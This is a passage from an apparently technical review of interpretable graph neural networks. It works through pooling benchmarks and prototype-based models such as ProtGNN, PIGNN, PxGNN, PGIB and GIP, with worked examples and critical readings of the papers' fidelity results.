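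Abate and colleagues give a better answer, having tested 19 pooling methods on six graph classification datasets, some of them synthetic. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the methods. ECPool merges the two ends of high-scoring edges, and k-MIS picks well-spaced nodes as centres and assigns the others to them. The CSBM dataset has two classes of random graphs, and the Multipartite dataset has ten classes.

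| Method | NCI1 | Reddit-Binary | CSBM | Multipartite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPool | 77 | 90 | 55 | 59 |
| MinCutPool | 78 | 90 | 67 | 61 |
| Graclus | 76 | 90 | 96 | 10 |
| ECPool | 78 | 90 | 99 | 10 |
| k-MIS | 77 | 91 | 99 | 63 |
| SAGPool | 77 | 87 | 75 | 51 |
| Top-k | 75 | 86 | 60 | 55 |

The choice of method makes little difference on NCI1 and Reddit-Binary, as Mesquita and colleagues would predict, but it can matter a great deal on the synthetic data. ECPool, for example, is almost perfect on CSBM and no better than guessing on Multipartite. The datasets that researchers use most are therefore poor at revealing how much the way a model merges nodes can matter. Abate and colleagues did not include random clusters or a model without pooling, so their results don't show how much of the accuracy on CSBM or Multipartite depends on the clusters being meaningful.

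They also tested whether the clustering losses find real groups when there are no labels to learn from. On a synthetic graph with five communities, DMoN, which rewards dense connections within clusters, scored 99 out of 100 for matching the true communities, while DiffPool scored 61. But DMoN was never the best method for classifying graphs, so clusters that match a graph's structure don't necessarily make a better classifier.

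HELP and SCN were designed to be interpretable, and their clusters often match known motifs, unlike DiffPool's. But Jürß and colleagues compared only different ways of computing HELP's clusters, and Magister and colleagues compared SCN with other trained models. Neither group tested random clusters or moved nodes between clusters in a trained model. The nitro group that HELP finds on Mutagenicity is therefore good evidence that its clusters are plausible, but it remains unknown how much its prediction depends on merging those three atoms.

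## How do models that compare a graph with prototypes work?

A prototype model learns a few typical examples of each class and labels a new graph by which one it resembles most. The explanation is the best-matching example and a similarity score, so a chemist could learn that a new compound was labelled mutagenic because it resembled a particular known mutagen. This helps only if the chemist can recognise the resemblance, and the way these models compute similarity doesn't guarantee that.

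### The idea from image recognition

The design comes from ProtoPNet, a model that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018) to identify bird species in photographs. ProtoPNet computes a vector for each cell in a 7 × 7 grid of the photograph. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, which are vectors of the same kind. For every prototype, the model finds the closest cell and turns the distance into a similarity score. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a prototype head of that species, and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototype wing. The model adds up the weighted scores for each species and chooses the species with the highest total.

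People can't look at a learned vector, so ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch in a training photograph of the same species and displays that patch. This step is called projection. An earlier prototype model drew its prototypes with a decoder, but the results weren't realistic when it was trained on natural photographs. Attention shows only which part of the picture mattered. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that projection offers more because it lets ProtoPNet also show a known case that this part resembles.

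### From an embedding to a label

*ProtGNN* (2021) applied the idea to graphs. Its encoder is an ordinary GNN that produces one embedding for the whole graph, and it has five prototypes for each class. If d² is the squared distance between the graph's embedding and a prototype, then

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, the scores are:

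| Squared distance | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 9.21 | 4.61 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The score rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. One prototype at a squared distance of 0.01 has a higher score than six prototypes at a squared distance of 1 combined.

A final layer computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class, and a softmax turns the sums into probabilities. Suppose each class has two prototypes, and each prototype counts only towards its own class, with a weight of 1. A molecule has squared distances of 0.1 and 10 from the mutagenic prototypes and 1 and 10 from the non-mutagenic ones. The scores add up to 2.49 for "mutagenic" and 0.79 for "non-mutagenic", which gives "mutagenic" a probability of 85 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the mutagenic prototype at a squared distance of 0.1, so that is the one to show the user.

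Training adds three losses to the usual classification loss:

- The cluster loss is the average squared distance from each training graph to the nearest prototype of its own class.
- The separation loss is minus the average squared distance to the nearest prototype of another class, so it falls as they move apart.
- The diversity loss penalises prototypes of the same class that point in nearly the same direction.

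If the molecule above is in the training set and really is mutagenic, it contributes 0.1 to the cluster loss and −1 to the separation loss. Training can reduce both by moving the molecule's embedding closer to the nearest mutagenic prototype and further from the nearest non-mutagenic one.

Projection is harder for graphs than for photographs because even a small molecule has hundreds of subgraphs, whereas ProtoPNet has only 49 patches to check in each picture. *ProtGNN* uses Monte Carlo tree search, as SubgraphX does, to search training graphs of the prototype's class for the subgraph whose embedding is closest to the prototype. That embedding then replaces the prototype.

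### Matching part of a graph

The basic version of ProtGNN compares the embedding of a whole graph with the embedding of a fragment. The two embeddings can be far apart even when the graph contains the fragment.

We can see this with the simple message passing used earlier, in which each atom adds its neighbours' vectors to its own. After one round, the vectors sum to (2, 4, 4) for a nitro group with its carbon and to (19, 4, 4) for the nine-bond molecule that contains it. The squared distance between these sums is 289, which gives a similarity of 0.003. With a mean readout, the similarity is 0.27, which is still low for a molecule that contains an exact copy of the prototype. A trained encoder can learn to ignore the ring, but then many larger graphs must have the same embedding as the fragment.

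ProtGNN+ is designed to solve this by finding the part of the input that matches each prototype. As in PGExplainer, a small network gives each edge a probability of belonging to the fragment, but here the network also takes the prototype as input, so the same molecule can yield a different fragment for each prototype. Two classes with five prototypes each give ten fragments. The encoder processes each fragment separately, and the similarity score depends on the fragment instead of the whole graph. In the example, selecting the nitro group and its carbon would reduce the distance to zero and raise the score to 9.21.

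The explanation then pairs a marked part of the new graph with the training fragment it resembles. *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, which introduces PGIB, argues that earlier methods still give prototypes too much information from the entire graph, so the prototypes can include irrelevant parts or miss the important ones.

### Comparing single nodes

*Prototype-Based Interpretable Graph Neural Networks* (Ragno, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2024) stays closer to ProtoPNet. Its model, called PIGNN in later work, treats each node's embedding as a patch. It compares every node with every prototype and keeps only the best match for each prototype. It needs no tree search because there are only as many candidates as nodes.

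Because the model keeps only the best match, it ignores how often a pattern occurs. A molecule with two identical nitro groups in symmetrical positions gets the same score for a nitro prototype as either group would give alone. This is fine when one occurrence decides the label, but PIGNN would struggle to tell graphs with two houses from graphs with three. GSAT marked all the houses in that task.

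To display a match, PIGNN highlights every node that could have influenced the best-matching node's embedding. Ragno and colleagues use three rounds of message passing, so PIGNN highlights all nodes up to three edges away. In the nine-atom molecule, the region around the nitrogen contains every atom except the carbon on the far side of the ring. The highlighting is correct, but it hardly narrows down which atoms produced the match.

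Such drawings can still reveal things that accuracy figures cannot. On BA-2Motifs, all of PIGNN's prototypes for the house class matched the house, but those for the other class matched a three-node loop instead of the five-node cycle. More than 86 per cent of that class's graphs had a similarity above 0.95 to these prototypes. Ragno and colleagues suspect an artefact of how the dataset was generated. The source of the loops is unclear, since a standard cycle graph in BA-2Motifs has about 25 nodes and 25 edges, which leaves room for only one loop.

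### Generating prototypes instead of finding them

*Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (Dai, 2022) introduces PxGNN, which generates its prototype graphs rather than searching the training data for them, as ProtGNN does. Dai argues that ProtGNN's search is slow and that fragments of the training data may not be very representative.

PxGNN first trains an encoder, together with a generator that learns to rebuild graphs from their node embeddings. It then clusters the graph embeddings of each class and picks the training graph nearest the centre of each cluster. Each prototype starts with the node embeddings of one of these graphs, which are then adjusted during training. The generator turns the adjusted embeddings into node features and a probability for every possible edge. The prototype keeps an edge from the original graph if its probability is above 0.2, and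 adds a new edge only if its probability is above 0.8.

To classify a graph, PxGNN encodes the generated prototypes, finds those most similar to the graph and takes a vote weighted by similarity. The model therefore uses the same prototypes it displays, and projection is unnecessary. The one small difference is that a plain drawing omits the fractional weights of the surviving edges. Because a loss keeps the prototypes' embeddings close to those of the original training graph, they are better described as edited training examples than as generated graphs.

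Dai measured prototype quality by giving the prototypes to a separately trained GNN and recording its confidence in the intended class. Average confidence was 94.5 per cent for PxGNN and 55.9 per cent for ProtGNN on MUTAG, and 94.9 and 62.3 per cent on the sentiment dataset Graph-SST2. The comparison favours PxGNN because its prototypes start as whole graphs, while ProtGNN's are fragments, which the separate GNN was never trained on. Dai also tuned the settings partly by prototype quality.

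PxGNN's prototype for MUTAG contains a carbon ring with a nitro group, which Dai counts as the correct pattern. But nitro groups can't separate the classes, since every molecule in the dataset has one. A better test used Syn-SST, a dataset made by distorting ten known graphs, five per class. PxGNN's prototypes averaged a distance of 2.23 from the originals in another network's embedding space, compared with 2.88 for prototypes built with PGExplainer and 2.94 for those built with SubgraphX. The results table doesn't include ProtGNN.

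### Prototypes for a model that already exists

*PAGE* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2022) looks for prototypes in an ordinary GNN after training. It takes the embeddings of all graphs that the GNN assigns to a class, divides them into two clusters and selects the three graphs nearest the centre of each cluster. It then looks for a pattern that the three graphs share.

The search scores triples of nodes, one from each graph, by multiplying their embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, three oxygens with the vector (0, 1, 1) score 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Replacing one of them with a carbon whose vector is (1, 1, 0) lowers the score to 1. From a high-scoring triple, the search moves to neighbouring nodes in all three graphs and again picks the highest-scoring triple. This produces one subgraph in each graph, and PAGE keeps the subgraph with the highest class probability under the GNN.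 It repeats the search from five starting triples.

Shin and colleagues compared PAGE with XGNN, which generates a graph to maximise a class's probability. On the large mutagenicity set, PAGE found both nitro groups and carbon rings, while XGNN found only nitro groups. Overlap with the expected pattern was 0.91 for PAGE and 0.69 for XGNN. On a dataset of molecules with and without benzene rings, it was 0.67 for PAGE and 0.25 for XGNN.

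They also trained GNNs on increasingly corrupted labels and checked whether less accurate networks gave the explanations lower probabilities. The rank correlation between accuracy and probability was 0.44 for PAGE and 0.25 for XGNN on mutagenicity, and 0.73 for PAGE and −0.40 for XGNN on graphs with added house-shaped subgraphs. This suggests that PAGE's prototypes reflect what a network has learned. But PAGE has the same weakness as other post-hoc methods, because the GNN never uses the prototypes to make a prediction.

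*DGPExplainer* (2026) applies post-hoc prototypes to graphs that change over time, and shows a risk of generating prototypes. A version of XGNN adapted to such graphs produced an empty graph for one class, because the model gave that class its highest probability when it received no graph. The paper's method avoids this by taking prototypes from explanations of real graphs. The empty graph may still be informative, because it could mean that the model treats that class as its default.

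### When similar embeddings don't look alike

The main objection to prototype models is that they measure similarity between embeddings, which can differ from the similarity people see. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that carefully designed noise, or even JPEG compression, could mislead ProtoPNet's matching and produce incoherent decisions.

The four-atom example has the same problem. The nitro group with its carbon has a sum of (2, 4, 4), and so does the chemically impossible arrangement of one oxygen bonded to a carbon and two nitrogens. The distance between the two sums is zero, so a prototype model would give the graphs the highest possible similarity, 9.21. Trained networks can tell these two graphs apart, but the cluster and separation losses depend only on class labels, so they don't require graphs that look different to have distant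 embeddings.

Chen, Li and colleagues had looked at the training and test patches closest to each ProtoPNet prototype, and reported that these patches generally showed the same feature, such as a head or a wing stripe. Prototypes whose nearest patches came from several species usually matched the background, and the model can discard them. These findings are reassuring about ordinary photographs, but they don't address the results of Hoffmann and colleagues, who altered the images.

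PxGNN's encoder should be less likely to give very different structures the same embeddings, because the embeddings have to contain enough information to rebuild the graph. Graph kernel networks compare graphs without embedding them as a whole. They learn small graphs as filters and score an input by, for instance, counting the walks (such as oxygen–nitrogen–oxygen) that it shares with each filter. This count is easier to check by eye than a distance between embeddings, although two different graphs can also share many walks.

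### What projection changes

Projection replaces the vector that the model learned with a different one, which could change the predictions. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes don't move far and the correct class has a large enough lead. With m prototypes per class, the required lead between the two highest totals is

2m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far the prototypes may move. *ProtGNN* has a similar theorem for graphs.

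The guarantee covers only very confident predictions, because (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2, however little the prototypes move. With five prototypes per class, the lead has to be more than 10 × log 2, or 6.93, which in a two-class task means a predicted probability above 99.9 per cent. With ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per class, the odds of the correct class against its closest rival have to exceed a million to one. Many less certain predictions will also stay the same, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

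Projection can change a prototype's meaning even if every label stays the same. Suppose a learned prototype lies between the embeddings of a nitro group and an amino group, because both occur in mutagenic molecules. Projection has to replace it with one of the two. If that is the nitro group, the user sees only a nitro group, although the learned embeddings may give molecules with either group a high score.

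An advantage of projection is that the prototype the model uses immediately after projection is exactly the embedding of the fragment shown. However, other fragments may have the same embedding, and the drawing shows only one of them.

### Duplicate prototypes and slow searches

Several prototypes for a class can show the same evidence, although a user who sees five may assume that the model has found five kinds. Without the diversity loss, *ProtGNN* learned nearly identical prototypes. Ragno and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15 prototypes per class on four datasets and found that the number had no general effect on accuracy. They explain that most of these classes depend on only a few patterns, so different prototypes show the same subgraphs.

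Dai varied the number of prototypes per class in PxGNN from two to six, with similar results. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, while a measure of how well the prototypes divide the data into separate clusters rose and then fell. Dai attributes the fall to several prototypes representing the same pattern, and suggests plotting these measures to choose the number of prototypes. Magister and colleagues also noticed that in GIP, which matches coarsened graphs with prototypes, the ten prototypes for each class of Reddit threads looked alike.

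Repeated prototypes do no harm if a class has only one motif. But the diversity loss may hide repetition without removing it, because it compares vectors, and vectors pointing in different directions can still correspond to fragments that look the same.

Training time is an easier problem to solve. *ProtGNN* reports that training took 177.9 seconds for an ordinary GNN, 506.3 for ProtGNN and 632.7 for ProtGNN+. Training ProtGNN+ with tree search, instead of the small network that selects fragments, would have taken more than two hours. ProtGNN+ therefore avoids most of this computation during training, though it still needs tree search for projection. PIGNN and PxGNN don't use tree search at all.

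### A test against random subgraphs

In 2023, Christiansen and colleagues tested whether these models' explanations were faithful. They trained ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN five times on each of four datasets. PIGNN+P uses ProtoPNet's distances, and PIGNN+T uses TesNet, a related design that keeps each class's prototypes at right angles to each other. For comparison, they replaced each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size.

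Their fidelity scores measure how often an alteration changes whether the model's answer is correct, so a good explanation has a low Fid− and a high Fid+. In each pair of numbers, the first is the explanation's score and the second is the random subgraph's.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Fid− | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | ProtGNN | 85 | 0.14, 0.23 | 0.21, 0.20 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 86 | 0.07, 0.20 | 0.33, 0.22 |
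| BBBP | PIGNN+T | 86 | 0.14, 0.22 | 0.30, 0.27 |
| MUTAG | ProtGNN | 82 | 0.10, 0.18 | 0.34, 0.20 |
| MUTAG | PIGNN+P | 82 | 0.26, 0.59 | 0.42, 0.52 |
| MUTAG | PIGNN+T | 84 | 0.40, 0.51 | 0.37, 0.40 |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+P | 100 | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.50 |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+T | 98 | 0.21, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.56 |
| BaMS | PIGNN+P | 96 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| BaMS | PIGNN+T | 92 | 0.46, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.56 |

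ProtGNN's explanations were not tested on the synthetic datasets because its accuracy there was too low, at 51 and 64 per cent.

The explanations usually preserved the answer better than random subgraphs did, but removing them often affected the answer no more than removing a random subgraph. In the most striking case, PIGNN+P labelled every graph in BA-2Motifs correctly, yet removing its explanations changed the answer for only 1 per cent of graphs, compared with 50 per cent for random subgraphs.

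Some of these scores don't reflect the quality of the explanations. If a model gives every damaged graph the same label and the two classes are equally common, half of its answers become wrong. This would produce the scores of exactly 0.50 on BA-2Motifs, and probably also PIGNN+P's four identical scores on BaMS. The MUTAG results are imprecise because each test set contained about 19 molecules, and a single molecule could change a run's score by 5 points.

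Christiansen and colleagues conclude that these models are better at giving necessary explanations than sufficient ones, but by their own definitions the results show the opposite. Their suggested cause is more convincing. A prototype model's explanation may be faithful when expressed as similarity scores but become unfaithful when the model translates it into nodes and edges, because that translation is inexact.

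### Removing prototypes instead of nodes

In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025), Liu, Ma and colleagues test prototypes by masking them in the model while leaving the graph intact. If a class's most heavily weighted prototypes explain how the model recognises that class, masking them should change the model's predictions. They report that masking had little effect in ProtGNN and PGIB, and conclude that these models' prototypes don't explain whole classes.

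This test avoids damaged graphs, but duplicate prototypes could produce the same result. If a class has five nearly identical prototypes, masking one or two leaves the others to provide the same evidence, just as a molecule with two nitro groups keeps its label when it loses one. The model would then depend on the pattern but not on any single prototype. Masking all similar prototypes together would help to show whether the model depends on the pattern.

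Liu and colleagues also propose an alternative, GraphOracle, which collects real subgraphs by random walks before training and measures how close each graph's embedding is to theirs. It has no learned prototype vectors to project, and they report training up to 12.76 times as fast. They read the importance of each subgraph for a class from the weights of the last layer. But if the network has more than one layer after the similarities, the earlier layers can mix the similarities, so that a weight in the last layer no longer corresponds to a single subgraph. GraphOracle also compares whole graphs with fragments by their embeddings, so, as with learned prototypes, a graph and a fragment with close embeddings may not look alike.

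In *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) find that researchers still judge prototype GNNs mostly by looking at pictures, and nobody has evaluated their explanations systematically. They propose ten measures, called AIM. One measures redundancy, which would expose duplicate prototypes. Others check whether changes to a prototype's nodes or edges lead to corresponding changes in the explanations of individual graphs.

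Some of these measures require a marked subgraph for each prediction. Proszewska and Siddharth had to develop a separate explainer, SHAPExplainer, to get one from graph kernel networks and prototype models. It traces the similarity scores back to the input. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another procedure therefore also applies to these models, although they were supposed to make such a procedure unnecessary.

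## What is gained by combining the approaches?

Combining two approaches can fix a specific weakness in one of them. PGIB extracts a subgraph before comparing it with prototypes, so it doesn't have to match a whole graph with a fragment. GIP merges nodes into clusters and matches the result with small learned graphs, so its prototypes can show how the parts of a large graph are arranged. Both fixes make sense, but each model's explanation still omits something that affects the label, and the tests in the original papers provide little evidence of whether the explanations improved.

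### PGIB: extract first, then compare

Seo, Kim and Park (2024) point out in *Interpretable Graph Model with Prototype-Based Graph Information Bottleneck* that ProtGNN's prototypes for mutagenic molecules tend to include carbon rings and leave out the nitro group. PGIB, which they introduced in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (2023), selects the important nodes first.

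A GNN computes an embedding h for every node, and a small network turns h into a probability of keeping that node. A random draw then sets λ to 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and the node's embedding becomes

z = λh + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is noise with the same mean and spread as the node embeddings. Dropping an atom therefore replaces its vector with noise, but the atom stays in the graph. The readout combines all the vectors into one embedding, and PGIB compares this with each prototype using the same similarity score as ProtGNN. The noise step comes from VGIB. As in GIB, a kept atom's vector still contains information about neighbours that PGIB drops.

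Training adds three losses to the usual classification loss. The compression loss limits how much the kept nodes reveal about the input. For a graph with n nodes, it is

−½ log A + A / 2n + B² / 2n

A is the number of dropped nodes, and B is the sum of the kept nodes' distances from the average embedding, in standard deviations. In the nine-atom molecule, the first two terms total −0.60 if PGIB drops every atom, −0.56 if it keeps only the nitro group, and 0.06 if it keeps all atoms but one. The last term increases when PGIB keeps atoms with unusual embeddings. If the embeddings have a single dimension and each of the three kept atoms is one standard deviation above the average, B is 3 and the term adds 0.5.

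The prototype loss ties the prototypes to the extracted subgraphs. In the better-performing version of PGIB, it is

−log (sum of exp(g/τ) over prototypes of the graph's own class / the same sum over all other prototypes)

where g is the similarity score and τ is a temperature. Take the molecule from the previous section, with squared distances of 0.1 and 10 from the mutagenic prototypes and 1 and 10 from the others. With τ = 1, the two sums are 12.1 and 3.1, and the loss is −1.36. If the distance of 0.1 shrank to 0.01, the loss would fall to −3.48.

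This loss has a looser connection to the information bottleneck than the model's name suggests. Seo and colleagues begin by rewriting the information that the subgraph G_S has about the label Y so that it includes the prototypes G_P:

I(Y; G_S) = I(Y; G_S, G_P) − I(Y; G_P | G_S)

The equation holds for any prototypes, so the exact objective doesn't favour one set over another. The paper then splits the last term in two and drops one part, because minimising it would make the prototypes harder to interpret. The remaining part favours prototypes that share information with the extracted subgraphs. This is a reasonable aim, but it comes from dropping a term and doesn't follow from the bottleneck.

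PGIB takes its connectivity loss from GIB. To compute it, PGIB builds a two-by-two table of the links within and between the kept and dropped parts, scales each row to add up to 1, and measures the distance from a table with no links between the parts. For the nine-atom molecule, the loss is 0.30 if PGIB keeps the nitro group and 1.58 if it keeps three ring carbons that aren't bonded to each other or to the nitrogen.

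In the experiments, the connectivity loss had a weight of 5, the prototype loss 0.01 to 0.1, and the compression loss 0.0001. The connectivity term therefore changes the total loss by 6.4 between the nitro group and the three carbons, while compression differences of the size calculated above change it by less than 0.0001. Accuracy fell when Seo and colleagues left out the compression loss, so it must have some effect, but the shape of PGIB's subgraphs probably depends much more on the preference for connected pieces.

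### Merging duplicate prototypes

PGIB also tries to remove duplicate prototypes. It measures how alike two prototypes are by comparing the scores they give to all the training subgraphs:

likeness of prototypes i and j = 1 / (sum of (g_i − g_j)² over the training subgraphs)

The method starts with seven prototypes per class. After 100 passes through the training data, and every 50 passes after that, it merges the most similar 30 per cent of prototype pairs by deleting one prototype from each pair and adding its output weights to the other's. If both prototypes gave every subgraph the same score g, merging them changes no predictions, because their output weights w₁ and w₂ satisfy w₁g + w₂g = (w₁ + w₂)g.

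This finds duplicates better than ProtGNN's diversity loss, which compares only the directions of the vectors. But the rule merges 30 per cent of the pairs even if none are duplicates. Magister and colleagues consider having to fix the number of prototypes per class a common drawback of prototype models. Merging only reduces this problem, since users still have to choose the starting number and the share to merge.

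The prototypes' variety also depends on other settings, such as the weight of the prototype loss. When Seo and colleagues set this weight to 1, the prototypes became less diverse. When the weight was too low, the prototypes no longer contained the nitro group that the extractor had found.

### A second route to the label

PGIB's final layer receives the similarity scores, but both papers state that it receives the subgraph's embedding as well. The total for each class is therefore

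total = (weights × similarity scores) + (further weights × subgraph embedding)

In the previous section's example, the prototypes contributed 2.49 to "mutagenic" and 0.79 to "non-mutagenic". If the embedding added 3 to "non-mutagenic", PGIB would choose that label, even though the best match was a mutagenic prototype. The 2023 paper illustrates PGIB's reasoning by listing the points from each prototype and choosing the class with the most points. Those illustrations leave out the embedding's contribution, so a reader can't tell whether the prototypes decided the label.

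The similarity scores are calculated from the same embedding, so the final layer could do almost as well without them. The masking test by Liu and colleagues suggests that something like this happens. On MUTAG, masking the most important prototypes changed the probability of the true label by less than 2 percentage points. Keeping only the most important ones lowered it by 21.5 points, whether they kept half of the prototypes or a quarter. On HIN, which contains networks of contacts between hospital staff and patients, the same step lowered it by 31.5 to 31.6 points.

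If keeping twice as many prototypes doesn't help, the missing information was probably outside the prototypes. Liu and colleagues conclude that PGIB's predictions depend mainly on the subgraph embedding. This conclusion fits the numbers if their test masked the embedding along with the other prototypes, as their description implies.

A reader can still use PGIB's marked subgraph, because both routes pass through it. The prototypes are harder to justify as an explanation because PGIB's design doesn't make the label depend on them, though they may be useful examples of a class.

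### Do the prototypes improve the subgraph?

The prototypes could still help indirectly, by training the extractor to choose better subgraphs. Seo and colleagues tested this on four molecular properties: stability in rat liver (RLM), stability in human liver (HLM), drug-likeness (QED) and activity against a dopamine receptor (DRD2). They marked the highest-scoring half of each molecule and measured how much accuracy fell when the model received only that half (Fid−) or only the other half (Fid+). Each cell gives Fid−, which should be low, then Fid+, which should be high.

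| Method | RLM | HLM | QED | DRD2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.478, 0.694 | 0.616, 0.778 | 0.498, 0.602 | 0.433, 0.740 |
| PGExplainer | 0.502, 0.632 | 0.620, 0.692 | 0.560, 0.598 | 0.540, 0.686 |
| GIB | 0.483, 0.654 | 0.643, 0.781 | 0.525, 0.601 | 0.428, 0.724 |
| VGIB | 0.463, 0.765 | 0.579, 0.792 | 0.487, 0.627 | 0.424, 0.756 |
| PGIB, no merging | 0.441, 0.747 | 0.593, 0.772 | 0.459, 0.613 | 0.406, 0.771 |
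| PGIB with merging | 0.415, 0.765 | 0.543, 0.796 | 0.447, 0.635 | 0.379, 0.781 |

VGIB is the most useful comparison because PGIB uses VGIB's noise step. Without merging, PGIB is better than VGIB on four of the eight scores and worse on the other four, so adding prototypes alone brought no clear benefit. With merging, PGIB is better on seven and equal on one. Merging improved every score by 0.01 to 0.05. The table has no standard deviations, so it's hard to know how much of this is due to chance.

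Even the best explanations performed badly in absolute terms. The model lost between 38 and 54 percentage points of accuracy when given only the half of the molecule that PGIB rated most important, and between 64 and 80 points when given only the other half. A comparison with random halves would have helped show how much of this loss comes simply from cutting molecules up.

The 2023 paper also shows drawings in which PGIB marks the nitro groups in MUTAG more cleanly than VGIB, ProtGNN and GNNExplainer do. Because every molecule in MUTAG has a nitro group, these drawings don't show that PGIB found what separates the classes. PGIB has no built-in chemical knowledge, and the paper lists as a limitation that an extracted subgraph may not match any real functional group.

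### GIP: learned graphs as prototypes

GIP is designed for labels that depend on the arrangement of large parts. Wang and colleagues give the example of enzymes, which differ from other proteins in how tightly their helices and sheets pack together. Marking a few amino acids can't show this, because the pattern may involve hundreds of them.

GIP coarsens a graph, deletes the weakest links, and compares the result with a fixed number of prototypes per class. Each prototype is a small graph. GIP learns a feature vector for each of its nodes, and a small network calculates the link between two nodes from their features. GIP needs no projection because it displays the same prototype graphs it uses for comparison. However, a drawing of a prototype shows only the links, because the nodes represent clusters and their learned features don't correspond to atom types or anything else a reader would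 recognise.

GIP makes the comparison with a random-walk kernel, which counts the walks that two graphs have in common. A walk moves from node to node along edges and may revisit nodes. The kernel counts shared walks in a product graph, which has a node for every pair made of one node from each graph. Two pairs are joined by an edge if their nodes are joined in both original graphs, so every walk in the product graph corresponds to a walk in each original graph. The kernel adds up the walks of up to R steps, weighting each by how well the features match at its two ends.

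We can calculate this by hand for a single edge and a triangle if every node's feature is 1 and R = 1. A walk of length 0 is a single node, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 shared walks of that length. The edge has 2 walks of length 1, one in each direction, and the triangle has 6, so there are 2 × 6 = 12 shared walks of length 1.

| Graphs compared | Length 0 | Length 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and edge | 4 | 4 | 8 |
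| Edge and triangle | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Triangle and triangle | 9 | 36 | 45 |

Larger graphs have more walks, so researchers often normalise the result by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two self-comparisons. For the edge and the triangle, this gives 18 / √(8 × 45) = 0.95 on a scale where identical graphs score 1, so the kernel barely separates them. Longer walks help in this case, lowering the score to 0.88 for R = 2 and 0.81 for R = 3.

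They don't always help. A ring of eight nodes and an open chain of eight nodes score 0.998 with both R = 1 and R = 3. Two separate triangles and a hexagon, which ordinary message passing can't tell apart either, score exactly 1 for any R. GIP's learned features can make the kernel more discriminating, but the distinction then depends on feature vectors that the drawings don't show.

GIP also uses the kernel without normalising it, so the prototype with the highest raw score may not be the closest match. In the table, the edge scores 18 with the triangle but only 8 with another edge. If these were two prototypes of the same class and the input were a single edge, GIP would present the triangle as the most similar prototype. Training can counteract this by adjusting the features, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

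The training loss avoids this problem by using a distance calculated from the kernel:

distance = √(½ × (K(a, a) + K(b, b)) − K(a, b))

For the edge and the triangle, this is √(26.5 − 18) = 2.92, and for two identical graphs it is 0. The loss pulls each graph towards all the prototypes of its own class, most strongly towards the furthest, and pushes it away from those of other classes. ProtGNN's cluster loss involves only the nearest prototype. A graph can be close to all the prototypes of its class only if they are close to each other, so GIP's loss encourages duplicate prototypes. GIP has a diversity loss to counteract this, but the conflict between the two losses may explain the lookalike prototypes that Magister and colleagues noticed in GIP.

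### GraphCycle and GraphFive

Wang and colleagues built two synthetic datasets of graphs made up of 8 to 15 random communities, where the label depends only on how the communities are arranged. In GraphCycle, the communities either form a cycle or don't. In GraphFive, they form a wheel, grid, tree, ladder or star. The graphs average about 300 nodes in GraphCycle and 380 in GraphFive.

Wang and colleagues report two main scores for the explanations. The first is called "explanation accuracy", but it measures the confidence with which a trained GNN assigns the explanation to the intended class. The second, consistency, is the normalised random-walk kernel between the explanation and the true pattern. In the table, KerGNN is a graph kernel network, and CAL is one of the subgraph models that can produce degenerate explanations.

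| Method | GraphCycle: confidence (%) | GraphCycle: consistency | GraphFive: confidence (%) | GraphFive: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIP | 93.5 | 0.89 | 79.1 | 0.80 |
| ProtGNN | 80.5 | 0.64 | 71.5 | 0.48 |
| KerGNN | 87.5 | 0.68 | 73.5 | 0.59 |
| GSAT | 89.9 | 0.63 | 57.8 | 0.75 |
| CAL | 83.4 | 0.65 | 80.1 | 0.36 |
| SubgraphX | 90.2 | 0.49 | 68.5 | 0.38 |
| GNNExplainer | 86.8 | 0.58 | 70.0 | 0.71 |

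GIP's lead in consistency may partly reflect how consistency is measured. GIP learns its prototypes with the same kind of kernel used to score consistency, and KerGNN is the only other kernel model in the table. The true pattern is also a small graph of communities, which is the form of graph GIP produces. GSAT and SubgraphX mark individual nodes inside the communities, so they would score badly even if they marked the right ones.

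The scale is also a problem, because a chain of eight communities scores 0.998 against a cycle of eight when node features are identical, although the two belong to opposite classes. GIP scores only 0.89, so we can't conclude from the score that it found a cycle. The published drawings are better evidence. In both datasets, GIP's prototypes resemble the true shapes, whereas ProtGNN's prototypes for the two classes of GraphCycle look much the same.

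Confidence and consistency measure different things, so an explanation can receive a high confidence score even when it is very different from the true pattern. CAL had the highest confidence on GraphFive but the lowest consistency, and SubgraphX had 90 per cent confidence on GraphCycle with a consistency of 0.49. On the five real datasets, GIP had the highest confidence on three (DD, MUTAG and COLLAB, a set of scientific collaboration networks) and came a close second on the other two.

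GIP labelled 82.5 per cent of GraphCycle correctly, compared with 81.2 per cent for an ordinary GNN, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. If GIP captured arrangements that other models miss, its lead should be much larger. The ordinary GNN therefore extracted nearly as much evidence from these graphs without any clusters or prototypes.

On PROTEINS, Wang and colleagues report that GIP's prototypes for enzymes have more and longer loops than those for other proteins, as biologists would expect. This agreement may be only in the word "loop". In a protein, a loop is a stretch of the chain that is neither a helix nor a sheet, while in a drawing of a graph it is a closed ring of nodes.

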